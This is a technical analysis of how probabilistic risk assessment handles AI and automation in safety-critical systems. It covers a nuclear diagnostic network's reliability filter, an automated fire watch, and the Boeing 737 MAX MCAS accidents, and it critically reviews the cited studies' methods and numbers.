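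Shortening the interpolation lengths from 20 to 5 raised the share of correct predictions that DARE rejected from 9.8 to 31.5 percent in a sample transient from the similar set, and from 92.3 to 98.0 percent in a hotter transient. With longer lengths, DARE rejects fewer correct predictions but is more likely to accept an incorrect one.

INL also searched automatically for the best interpolation lengths. On the training data, lengths of about 27 kilograms per second for flow and 23 °C for the plenum temperature let through no wrong predictions and rejected only 5.9 percent of the correct ones. But on the similar test set, the same lengths let some wrong predictions through. Shorthill and colleagues put the number at about 500, but their table gives wrong predictions as 2 percent of those accepted, which would be about 8,000. They conclude that people should choose the interpolation lengths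 for practical reasons and leave a margin.

An earlier version of the method also accepted some errors. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, tested it on a deliberately poor network for the same reactor. On transients like those in training, the filter accepted 635 wrong predictions, or 4.4 percent of all the predictions it accepted. On more severe transients, it accepted 400, or 5.5 percent. It caught nearly 90 percent of the wrong predictions in both cases.

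INL also tested DARE with a faulty sensor. In one simulated accident, the plenum temperature reading drifted upwards by 0.1 °C per second, so it was 20 °C too high by the end. DARE rejected all 1,310 of the network's wrong predictions, but also 376 of the 691 correct ones. INL assumed that only one input drifts at a time. A sensor stuck at a normal value would be harder to detect, because its readings would still resemble the training data.

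### Why the score is not a failure probability

A PRA analyst would want to turn the score r into a failure probability for the fault tree. Shorthill and colleagues tried this and advise caution with the result. They treated 1 − r as the failure rate at each use of the network and put it into a standard reliability formula. The probability of getting through u uses without a failure is then:

R(u) = Q × e^(−(1 − Q × average K) × u)

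Suppose Q is 1 and the average closeness is 0.95, so the new cases are very close to the training data. The formula gives a reliability of 0.61 after 10 uses and 0.007 after 100. The network makes ten predictions a second in these tests, so its calculated reliability would be close to zero after ten seconds.

Shorthill and colleagues object to this formula for two reasons. First, the result is erratic, because the closeness changes with every input and the formula applies the latest value to all the earlier uses. After 100 uses, an input with a closeness of 1 gives a reliability of 1, but if the next input has a closeness of 0.9, the reliability drops to about 0.00005. Second, the reliability falls with use, although software does not wear out.

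The second objection needs qualification, because even a system that never wears out is less likely to get through 100 uses without a failure than through one. The mistake is to treat 100 successive predictions as independent chances to fail. In an accident they are nearly the same case, so a fixed network that gets one right will probably get the next one right too.

The alternative they offer is simpler:

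R = Q × expected average K

In the example, this gives a constant 0.95. Shorthill and colleagues say this formula may also be incomplete, because it reflects only the network's performance in training and how well the data cover the new cases. Sensor drift or a change in the plant could change the reliability, but the formula doesn't include them. The researchers still recommend using DARE to judge individual predictions as they arrive.

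A more basic problem in INL's test results is that the score measures closeness to the training data, not the probability that a prediction is correct. Every rejected prediction scored 0.5 or less, so if the score were a probability of success, at most about half of them should have been correct. The actual share was 69 percent in the hotter set, 60 percent in the colder set and 37 percent in the similar set. Scores in the same range corresponded to very different error rates, depending on the type of accident.

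An analyst who used 1 − r as a failure probability would therefore greatly overstate the network's errors in the hotter accidents. To convert the score properly, the analyst would have to measure how often predictions with each score are correct for each kind of accident in the PRA.

The network's own uncertainty can also help detect unfamiliar cases. *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) describes several techniques for measuring it, including training a group of networks from different random starting points and comparing their estimates. If three networks estimate 649, 650 and 651 °C, the standard deviation is less than 1 °C and the case is probably familiar. If they estimate 680, 700 and 720 °C, the standard deviation is about 16 °C and the system can reject the result. This approach does not detect errors in the simulator either,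 because networks trained on the same wrong data can produce similar wrong estimates.

### What failure-free tests can show

A more conventional way to get a failure probability is to count failures in tests. DARE accepted no wrong predictions in the 255 transients of the similar set, if the unexplained 180 are left aside. But a result of no failures does not show that the failure probability is zero. If the probability of at least one accepted error in a transient is p, and the transients are independent, the chance of seeing none in 255 is:

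(1 − p)^255

This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.012. The test can therefore support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1.2 percent per transient. For any test without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

The 510,000 predictions should not be counted as separate trials, because neighbouring predictions are a tenth of a second apart and come from the same accident. Counting them separately would give an unjustifiably low upper limit of about 0.0006 percent. Using all 765 transients in the three sets as trials would lower the limit to about 0.4 percent, but only for a plant whose accidents come in the same mix of similar, hotter and colder cases.

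Bye's figure for process control is one in a million. If that means one failure per million transients, INL would need about three million independent transients without a failure to support it, nearly 12,000 times as many as in one test set. At 200 seconds each, they would cover 19 years of reactor time. A simulator could run them faster than real time, but any errors in the simulator would affect all the runs, and INL would have to repeat the test for each new version of the network.

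INL's tests also covered only partial loss of flow, so they provide no failure probability for, say, a leak in the coolant system.

But not every component in a PRA needs a failure rate as low as one in a million. A tested limit of 1.2 percent is within the usual range of human error probabilities, and it could be good enough for an adviser if other barriers also had to fail before an accident.

### Resting the safety claim on the architecture

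In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway propose relying on those other barriers. They argue that a plant can use AI safely even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe. They cite papers from 1993 showing that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that critical software needs. Engineers would also need to understand or control a program's internal workings, which for large neural networks is impractical or would restrict what the networks can do.

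They also discuss filters on an AI's output, such as DARE. These filters discard every answer they can't accept, even one better than a conventional algorithm's, so they limit how good the AI can be. In INL's results, for example, the network was correct in 79 percent of the hotter cases, but DARE let through only 32 percent.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer to monitor the plant rather than the AI's output. In their main design, an AI controller takes over from an existing control system, which stays as a back-up. In every cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and gives control to either the AI or the old controller. A separate safety function, such as a reactor trip system, can still shut the process down. The AI can keep learning in service because the safety argument does not depend on its behaviour.

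In this design, the AI is treated mainly as a reliability problem. A bad decision by the AI might trigger an unnecessary shutdown, but the safety function would prevent harm. The developers would have to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function.

A PRA would still have to account for how often the AI causes the safety function to act. Suppose a plant needs its safety function once in ten years, and the function fails with probability 0.001. The function would then fail when needed 0.0001 times a year on average. If a new AI controller causes one extra demand a year, that rate rises to about 0.001, even though the safety function is as reliable as before. Winther and Fredriksen expect the monitor and the old controller to prevent most of these extra demands, and an analyst would have to check that they do.

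Their second design is for systems without a separate safety function. The developers then have to prove three claims:

- the monitor detects that the system is leaving its permitted range and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe
- the old controller can avoid an unsafe state from there
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail

Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough to leave time for the transfer. The old controller's past record would be only partial evidence for the second claim, because the controller would now take over only when the plant was already close to an unsafe state.

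The AI's quality still matters here, but it is easier to measure. Suppose the AI takes the system to the edge of its permitted range ten times a year, and the monitor and the old controller each fail with probability 0.001. The system then becomes unsafe about 0.02 times a year. If the AI reaches the edge only once in ten years, the rate falls to 0.0002 times a year. Engineers can estimate how often the AI reaches the edge from a few years of operation, but that is too little data to estimate a failure rate of one in a million. They can analyse the monitor and the old controller with established methods.

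This is a good argument for separate analysis of the conventional parts. Bye similarly holds that the safety claim may rest on traditional systems in parallel with the AI. But the argument depends on those systems being independent of the AI. If the monitor uses the same sensors as the AI, one false reading could cause errors in both.

The proposal is also about AI that controls a process directly, and Winther and Fredriksen expressly leave out the interaction between people and AI. In NAMAC, operators take the place of the old controller, so the three claims become that the system warns the crew in time, that the crew can manage the accident without the AI's estimate, and that the AI does not make the crew more likely to fail. The third claim is much harder to prove for a crew than for a circuit, because crews can get out of practice.

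### Who acts when DARE rejects an estimate

INL's design for DARE sends a rejected prediction to "auxiliary functions", which could be any method that does not rely on the training data. The analysis does not specify what they are or how often they fail. A PRA needs this information because DARE rejected more than two thirds of the predictions in the hotter set.

Other work on NAMAC offers two possibilities. In *Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) first let the system choose another diagnostic network from a collection. They assume it can always find a suitable one, which is a strong assumption because networks trained on similar simulations could all lack data for the same severe accident.

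The second possibility is to shut the reactor down. In the original design by Lin and colleagues, NAMAC compares the state of the plant with its own forecast after each control action. If the two differ too much, it alerts the operators and recommends a scram (a rapid shutdown). In the later version by Wang and colleagues, the system sends the operator a scram signal if the diagnostic network is outside its data coverage at the time of this check. The fuel temperature at the time of the check is itself an estimate from a diagnostic network. If the same network also supplied the starting point for the forecast, an error could affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed.

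A shutdown is usually the safe choice, but the fuel keeps producing heat afterwards and still needs coolant. If the system recommended a scram after every rejection, it would also recommend one in many accidents that the crew could have controlled. In both versions, the recommendation or signal goes to the operators, who still have to decide and act.

The crew would have to do this during an accident, just after losing an estimate they had relied on. They could not tell from the rejection what had caused it. The accident might be more severe than the training cases, the network might have made an error, or a sensor might have drifted, in which case the crew's own display could be wrong too.

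The joint calculation from the first section can include rejections as a third outcome:

P(crew fails) = P(accepted and correct) × P(crew fails, given a correct estimate) + P(accepted and wrong) × P(crew fails, given a wrong estimate) + P(rejected) × P(crew fails, given no estimate)

Suppose the crew has to make its decision at a random moment in one of the hotter transients. DARE then accepts a correct estimate with probability 0.32 and rejects the estimate with probability 0.68, and the second term is zero. As before, assume illustrative crew failure probabilities of 0.01 without AI and 0.003 with a correct estimate. If a crew that loses the estimate performs as well as a crew without AI, the total failure probability is about 0.008, slightly lower than without AI. But if a crew that is used to the tool fails with probability 0.05 when DARE rejects the estimate, the total is about 0.035,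 3.5 times the probability without AI.

With these numbers, the tool helps only if the crew's failure probability after a rejection stays below about 0.013. An analysis of the network alone that counted only accepted errors would give it a failure probability of zero in all these cases.

The crew can also affect the network. In INL's simulations, the second pump starts to speed up just as the first begins to slow down, so the data include no time for the operators to notice the problem, read the recommendation and act. While a real crew did this, the flow would be lower and the fuel probably hotter than in the simulation, and the plant could move away from the training data. DARE would then reject more estimates, which might slow the crew further. The rejection rate in the calculation therefore depends partly on how quickly the crew acts, so tests of the network alone can't measure it.

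## An AI fire watch in place of a human patrol

NAMAC advises operators, who keep their task, whereas an automated fire watch replaces the human watcher with a camera and an image classifier. Because nobody else watches the same scene, there is no second observer for the AI to mislead, which makes the fire watch a good candidate for separate analysis.

A fire watch is a worker who looks for fire where the usual protection is out of service or the danger is higher than normal. According to *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell, 2019), US plants post one when work on a fire protection system disables it, and during hot work such as welding. The worker might watch one room for hours, so plants could save labour by automating the job.

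Under the NRC's definition, fire watches detect fires and also identify activities and conditions that could start one, and they should know how to use an extinguisher and report a fire.

INL has built two detectors for this purpose. Al Rashdan and colleagues tested the first on 62 online videos, half of them with fire. It missed no fires and had a false alarm rate of 8 percent. By the calculation in the previous section, detecting all 31 fires supports only a claim that the miss probability is below about 9 percent. The false alarm rate may also be understated. Eight percent of the 31 videos without fire isn't a whole number, so the figure probably means 5 of all 62 videos, or 16 percent of those without fire.

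The second detector classifies single video frames and could use a plant's existing cameras. Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza (2021), in *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments*, report an accuracy above 95 percent on 2,474 test images from public collections. At one frame per second, a camera produces 28,800 frames in an eight-hour shift. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only one frame in 1,000, it would flag about 29 frames in a shift with no fire, so it would need a rule such as raising an alarm only after several positive frames in a row.

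### Where detection enters the fire risk

In outline, a fire PRA multiplies three factors:

core damage frequency from fire = ignition frequency × P(fire not suppressed in time) × P(core damage, given the fire damage)

"In time" means before the fire damages cables or equipment that the plant needs for safety. With illustrative values of 0.001 ignitions a year, 0.1 and 0.01, the product is 0.000001 per year. The AI's detection affects the second factor, 0.1.

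The Socio-Technical Risk Analysis (SoTeRiA) Laboratory at the University of Illinois has proposed a way to estimate that effect. In *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants*, Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) start from a standard event tree with prompt, automatic and manual detection and suppression. A continuous human fire watch counts as prompt detection, and the AI replaces the human fire watch in the tree.

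The example is a fire in a rubbish bin near cable trays. A fire model first calculates the heat and smoke if nobody intervenes. The classifier then receives simulated pictures of this fire and gives a probability and time of detection. A human performance model adds the response times and possible errors of the people who act on the alarm. Finally, the fire model runs again with the resulting suppression time to calculate how hot the cables become.

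The human model uses these times for the first response:

| Action after the AI detects the fire | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Control room operator diagnoses the signal | 15 s |
| Operator contacts a first responder | 75 s |
| Responder reaches the room and reports back | 120–480 s |
| Responder finds the fire | 35 s |
| Responder starts to use an extinguisher | 20 s |

The total is 445 seconds, or more than seven minutes, if the journey time is in the middle of its range. If the responder can't put the fire out, the operator calls the fire brigade. With the same typical values, the brigade starts to suppress the fire nearly 40 minutes after detection.

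A human fire watch with an extinguisher is already in the room. Khalid and colleagues assume that a fire takes between 38 seconds and about 33 minutes to reach its peak, with all times in that range equally likely. About a fifth of fires would therefore peak in less than 445 seconds, before the responder could act, even if the AI detected them at once. Not all of these fires would damage a cable, but comparing only detection times would leave out the responder's delay.

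As in separate analysis, the AI and the people each have their own failure probabilities in this model, but the simulated fire connects them. If the alarm is late, the responder faces thicker smoke, and poor visibility can raise the probability of human error. The analysts estimate that probability with the NRC's IDHEAS method, but they set the method's probability that people run out of time to zero because the fire simulation already accounts for time.

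### Probabilistic validation step by step

Few plants have data on how an AI fire watch performs in service. The laboratory addresses this with probabilistic validation, a method it first developed for simulation models that lack enough test data. Khalid and colleagues define trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that the automation will function as expected. They measure it by the epistemic uncertainty in the output, which comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge, such as day-to-day differences in how long a responder takes.

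Analysts first identify the sources of uncertainty. For the classifier, the laboratory asked six experts to rate the importance of factors such as training data and model design on a scale from 1 to 5. Two had replied by the time of publication. One rated the operating environment 2, and the other rated it 5.

Next, the analysts propagate the uncertainties through the coupled model in two nested loops. The outer loop sets a value for each unknown fact, such as the location of the fire. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates many fires with different chance events. Each pass of the outer loop gives one probability distribution for the result, and together these distributions form a band called a probability box.

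Suppose the inner loop simulates 1,000 fires under each set of assumptions, and the number that damage the cable ranges from 50 under one set to 200 under another. The probability of cable damage then lies between 0.05 and 0.2. Simulating more fires would make both figures more precise, but only better knowledge of the unknown facts would narrow the range.

The analysts also have to add the uncertainty in the models themselves and then compare the total with an acceptance criterion. If the total does not meet the criterion, they rank the sources of uncertainty by their contribution and collect data on the largest.

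The method depends on a complete list of sources of uncertainty, but the list in the case study leaves a large gap by omitting the camera, the lighting and the classifier. Of its 23 uncertain inputs, 16 are human response times and seven describe the fire, the cable and the room. Khalid and colleagues say they want to study the effect of camera position and quality. They also plan to estimate the classifier's uncertainty by comparing the classifier with another AI classifier instead of with real fires. If both had learned from similar images, their agreement would make the uncertainty band too narrow.

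The definition of trustworthiness would also make a detector fully trustworthy if engineers knew for certain that it missed half of all fires, because its miss probability would have no epistemic uncertainty. The comparison with the criterion has to rule out such a detector.

### A criterion for the detector or for the plant

Analysts can set the criterion either on the automation's output, for example as a maximum miss probability, or on plant risk. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, allow both. They consider a simulation result acceptable for a PRA if the final risk estimate stays safely within regulatory limits and the analysts have included every important source of uncertainty.

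The same detector can meet one criterion and fail the other. Suppose its miss probability is between 0.02 and 0.08, and a plant wants to use it in two rooms, each with 0.001 ignitions a year. Assume every missed fire damages the cables in the room. One criterion limits the miss probability to 0.1, and the other limits the added core damage frequency to 0.000001 per year, compared with a watch that never misses. These numbers are illustrative.

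| Room | P(core damage, given the fire damage) | Added core damage frequency at a miss probability of 0.08 | Detector criterion | Plant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00000008 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.1 | 0.000008 | Pass | Fail |

If the detector criterion were 0.05, the detector would fail it in both rooms, but its effect on plant risk in room A would still be acceptable.

The plant criterion is closer to what a regulator wants to control, but a poor detector can meet it. In room A, a detector that missed 99 percent of fires would add 0.00000099 per year and pass, almost entirely because of the room. Fire watch equipment has to be mobile, so a plant could later move the detector to room B. Small additions also accumulate. The detector in the table would pass in each of 20 rooms like room A, but the 20 rooms together would add 0.0000016 per year. A plant that uses a risk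 criterion should therefore specify the permitted locations, count their added risk together and keep a minimum standard for the detector itself.

### Only a demonstration so far

Khalid and colleagues report one numerical result for the AI, an accuracy of about 98.5 percent on validation images. They trained the classifier on 10,000 virtual-reality images, 50 from each of 200 simulated fire scenarios. They don't report missed fires and false alarms separately, give an uncertainty band or core damage frequency, or say whether the detector is acceptable.

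An accuracy of 98.5 percent per image is not the probability of detecting a fire. The classifier processes many images of a fire as it grows, so it could miss the fire in the first images and still raise the alarm early enough. It could also miss a partly hidden fire in every image.

The published procedure has another problem in the AI detection step. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and continues to the human response only if the number is greater than the probability of detection. With a detection probability of 0.985, the simulated AI would miss 98.5 percent of fires. The rule is correct if the variable is the probability of a miss, so this may be only a labelling mistake, but anyone repeating the calculation would need to check.

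The original plan was more ambitious. In the project abstract, *Probabilistic Validation and Risk Importance Ranking Methodology*, Mohaghegh (2021) promised two case studies and the use of experimental facilities at the Illinois Fire Service Institute. The US Department of Energy granted the project $800,000 for 2021 to 2024 (SoTeRiA Laboratory, 2021). In 2024, Bui and colleagues still described the fire watch as a demonstration in progress. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports no fire-watch results and describes newer projects, including a maintenance model with trust in AI as a factor.

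The SoTeRiA Laboratory describes live-fire experiments to validate its model of manual detection and suppression, and Sakurahara says the fire-crew tests took place at the institute. The model of how the remaining people respond therefore has some experimental support, while the published accuracy of the Illinois classifier comes entirely from simulated images.

### How far separate analysis works

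Separate analysis is well suited to the detection step. The input is a video image and the output is "fire" or "no fire", so the component comes close to Bye's idea of confinement. Engineers can also test it on real fires, whereas they can't stage a reactor accident. Detecting about 300 independent test fires without a miss would support a miss probability below 1 percent, if the fires resembled those the plant expects.

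A single average miss probability could still distort the PRA, because large fires are easier to see and harder to put out. Suppose nine fires in ten are small and harmless, and the detector misses 5 percent of small fires and 0.5 percent of large ones. Its average miss probability is then 0.0455. Multiplying this average by the one-in-ten share of large fires gives a probability of 0.00455 for a dangerous missed fire, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005. The separate calculation therefore overstates the risk by a factor of about nine. Khalid and colleagues recognise this kind of dependence and intend to include it, but they had not finished calculating the correlations.

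Dependence can also make the risk higher than the separate calculation suggests. A plant often posts a fire watch because another detector or a sprinkler system is out of service. If the analyst gives that system its normal reliability in the same event tree, the calculation includes protection that is unavailable.

### The people who remain

The operator and the first responder have to confirm each alarm, and nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose the detector runs for 1,000 hours a year in one room and gives a false alarm every 100 hours, or ten a year. If the room has a real fire once in 1,000 years, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real fire. Operators might then wait for a second signal before they send anyone. The event tree by Khalid and colleagues starts with a real fire, so it has no branch for a false alarm and no way for earlier false alarms to affect the response.

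If no other system detects the fire, the second factor in the fire risk becomes:

P(fire not suppressed in time) = P(AI misses it) + P(AI detects it) × P(people fail, given the alarm)

Suppose the AI misses 2 percent of fires and people fail to suppress the fire in time after 5 percent of real alarms. The probability that a fire isn't suppressed in time is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.069. Engineers could make the detector more sensitive and halve the misses to 1 percent. But if the extra false alarms raised the human failure probability to 0.2, the overall probability of failure would rise to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.208. A separate analysis of the detector would count the drop in misses but leave out this threefold rise in overall failures.

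Whether anyone is near the fire depends on why the plant needs the watch. During hot work, the welder is still there and should have the training and equipment to fight a fire. In an empty room with a disabled sprinkler system, nobody is there until the first responder arrives. But an empty room is easier for the AI to monitor. During hot work, a cutting torch produces a flame, so a detector that treats every flame as a fire could raise alarms throughout the job.

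A human watch can also prevent fires, for example by stopping a welder from working next to oily rags. A classifier trained only to recognise fire gives no warning before ignition. If human watches prevented half of the fires that would otherwise start, removing them would double the ignition frequency. Core damage frequency from those fires would double too, even if the AI detected fires as reliably as a person and help arrived just as quickly.

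The same worker might notice faults unrelated to fire, such as a leaking pipe or a damaged cable. These belong outside the fire calculation, in the part of the PRA that covers the probability that safety equipment has a hidden fault when the plant needs it. To account for the loss of these observations, an analyst would need records of what fire watches report besides fires, and would need to identify who, if anyone, will inspect the room once the watch has gone.

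## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control function

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, not AI. The case matters for nuclear risk models because the safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots to recognise and correct the fault if the system acted when it shouldn't. In two accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

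### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. Boeing found in tests that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots call this kind of adjustment trimming.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It trimmed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse this trim with electric switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

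The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. The false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It lowered the captain's airspeed and altitude readings below the first officer's, and this disagreement triggered alerts.

### Three flights with the same kind of fault

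The NTSB describes three flights on which this happened. On the first, a Lion Air crew noticed after several automatic movements that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used two cutout switches, which disconnect both the electric trim and MCAS. He switched the trim back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

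The aircraft's next flight, Lion Air flight 610, had a different crew. After they retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation with the electric trim switches, but at the end they did not counter it fully, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain reversed only part of the first MCAS movement. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew used the cutout switches to stop MCAS, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had probably turned electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the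 nose down again.

### What the hazard assessment assumed

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It reasoned that pilots would readily notice the movement and could return to level flight with the column or the trim. It also reasoned that if the movement continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure.

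Pilots tested this in an engineering simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause such a command. The test pilots therefore had only some of the cues the accident crews had, and none of the competing alerts.

| Cue or alert | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turns | Present | Present |
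| Column becomes heavier | Present | Present |
| Nose moves down | Present | Present |
| Stick shaker | Absent | Present on both |
| Airspeed disagreement alert (IAS DISAGREE) | Absent | Present on both |
| Altitude disagreement alert (ALT DISAGREE) | Absent | Present on both |
| Master Caution alert | Absent | Present on Flight 302 |

The missing alerts matter because each can point to a different procedure. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser. According to the NTSB, neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests evaluated how the combined alerts might affect which procedure the pilots chose.

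The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, also asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the flight control system. The team included members from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. It published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, taking one to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees before the pilot stepped in. The first automatic movements on the accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, which at that rate would be 2.7 and 2.4 degrees. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the review team found no studies to support it.

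Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would retrim the aircraft after each. If a crew instead reversed only two thirds of each 2.4-degree movement, the aircraft would be left 0.8 degrees out of trim after one activation and 2.4 degrees after three.

A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures considered only the worst case for the sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case already counted as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. But MCAS made a fault in one sensor much more dangerous, and a single fault is far more likely than two together.

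The pilots also lacked information. An early draft of the crew operating manual described MCAS, but the description was gone from later versions.

### How one fault affected both factors

In the terms of a PRA, the probability of an accident from this fault is:

P(accident) = P(false reading sets off MCAS) × P(crew fails, given the false reading)

The simulator tests addressed a different second factor, the probability that the crew fails when the only problem is a stabiliser movement. Suppose, for illustration, that a false reading sets off MCAS once in a million flights, and that crews fail to correct a stabiliser movement alone with probability 0.001. That gives one accident in a billion flights. If the false reading also sets off the stick shaker and the alerts, and crews then fail with probability 0.3, there is about one accident in 3.3 million flights, 300 times as many.

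The "major" classification rested on the assumption that the crew would respond correctly. It did not use a crew failure probability, but the assumption amounts to a second factor close to zero. It also affected the first factor, because a hazard's class determines how reliable the equipment has to be. By expecting too much of the pilots, Boeing also set too low a reliability requirement for the automation.

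In another part of the assessment, Boeing did multiply probabilities. An MCAS failure classed as "hazardous" could have a probability of at most 0.0000001. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 0.001, the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. The system could then fail with probability 0.0001 and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 0.001 came from guidance for choosing flight tests, not for calculating risk.

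The false reading made the pilots' task more confusing and physically harder. Once they had cut out the electric trim, they had to turn a trim wheel by hand, and the force this takes rises with airspeed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. A crew that took longer to sort out the alerts would therefore need more force to turn the wheel. The review team found that the trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the real forces, so the simulator could not have shown this effect.

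In the first section's example of a shared faulty sensor, the operators had no reason to act because the display looked normal. The 737 crews received plenty of warnings, many of which indicated problems somewhere other than the stabiliser.

The three flights give a rough check on the assumed crew response. If crews failed with probability 0.01 and the flights were independent, the chance of losing at least two of the three aircraft would be about 0.0003. The sample is biased, because investigators examined these flights as a result of the crashes, and other crews might have handled the same fault without attracting attention. But with a failure probability of 0.01, it would take about 200 such flights to expect two losses.

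### The reanalysis of Flight 302

In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (2026), Jafarli and Al-Douri applied an HRA method called Phoenix to Flight 302. Phoenix comes from nuclear power, but analysts can use it in other fields.

The method starts with a crew response tree, a flowchart of the ways a crew and a system can interact. The tree begins with a safety function, which here is to keep the aircraft stable and land it. Each branch point is a task at which the crew can succeed or fail. Jafarli and Al-Douri took five tasks from the runaway stabiliser checklist.

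A fault tree then breaks down the failure at each branch point into crew failure modes, which are specific ways of failing to take in information, decide or act. The original method has 19 of these, and the reanalysis adds a twentieth, "No Action Taken". The results for Flight 302 are:

| Task | Failures in the accident | Other failures considered possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the control column | None | Too much force |
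| Disengage the autopilot | Misunderstood the checklist, did not adapt it, took no action | Too late |
| Disengage the autothrottle | Did not respond to the stick shaker, took no action | Too late |
| Set the cutout switches | Too late | No action |
| Trim by hand | Misjudged why the wheel would not turn, used electric trim | No action |

Seven failure modes occur 13 times in the tree: nine times in acting, three times in deciding and once in taking in information. In their conclusion, Jafarli and Al-Douri describe all 13 as observed, but in their detailed account five are only possible failures.

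The most useful result is how the tasks were connected, with an early failure making a later task almost impossible. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, stayed on after the stick shaker started, although the procedure was to turn it off. The aircraft flew too fast, so the trim wheel was too heavy to turn. The first officer said that it wasn't working, and the crew switched the electric trim back on, which allowed MCAS to act for the fourth time.

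The autopilot branch is less convincing. Jafarli and Al-Douri report that the autopilot disconnected by itself before MCAS first acted, and that MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. The crew therefore had no autopilot to disengage when the stabiliser began to move. The branch is there because the checklist includes the step, but it does not explain this part of the accident.

### How far the numbers rest on judgement

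Jafarli and Al-Douri use Bayesian networks to estimate a probability for each failure mode. The bottom layer contains performance-influencing factors such as training and stress. These factors affect failure mechanisms, such as degraded attention, which raise the probability of a failure mode. For example, the base probability that a pilot handles the control column incorrectly is 0.00029. High stress and degraded attention raise it by a factor of about 2.8, to 0.0008.

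The fault trees then combine these values into a failure probability for each of the five tasks. Trimming by hand has the highest probability. Disengaging the autopilot and disengaging the autothrottle also have high probabilities, while holding the column and setting the cutout switches have the lowest.

The base probabilities and multipliers come from Levine's *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (2025), which lists the lack of validated models and data as an obstacle to accurate HRA. For the Phoenix method itself, Ekanem combined values from other HRA methods, operating experience at nuclear plants and expert estimates (*A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*). Jafarli and Al-Douri therefore had no failure rates measured in 737 cockpits. They also chose the conditions, such as high stress, after reading how the flight ended.

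They consider the low values for the column and the cutout switches reasonable because the crew succeeded at those steps. But one success is weak evidence that the probability of failure is low, since a crew that fails half the time could easily succeed once. Their own tree also lists the cutout switches as set too late.

The treatment of dependence between the tasks is another weakness. Setting stress to "high" throughout accounts for one shared cause, and Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, point out that shared organisational or design factors often cause linked errors. The missing description of MCAS in the manual is one such factor. But the heavy trim wheel links the tasks physically, so the probability of failing to trim by hand should depend on whether the crew has already turned off the autothrottle. Jafarli and Al-Douri instead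 calculate each task's probability from its own failure modes.

The tree and the chain of events are therefore better supported than the probabilities. An analyst can use the tree and the chain to identify which tasks need to be studied together, but can't tell from the probabilities how often another crew would lose the aircraft after the same fault.

Jafarli and Al-Douri model only the crew and leave the failure modes of the automation to future research, although they present their work as a step towards analysing people and AI together. Their analysis covers the second factor in the formula, the crew's failure given the false reading. BAHAMAS, INL's method for protection software, models failures of the software but not of the crew.

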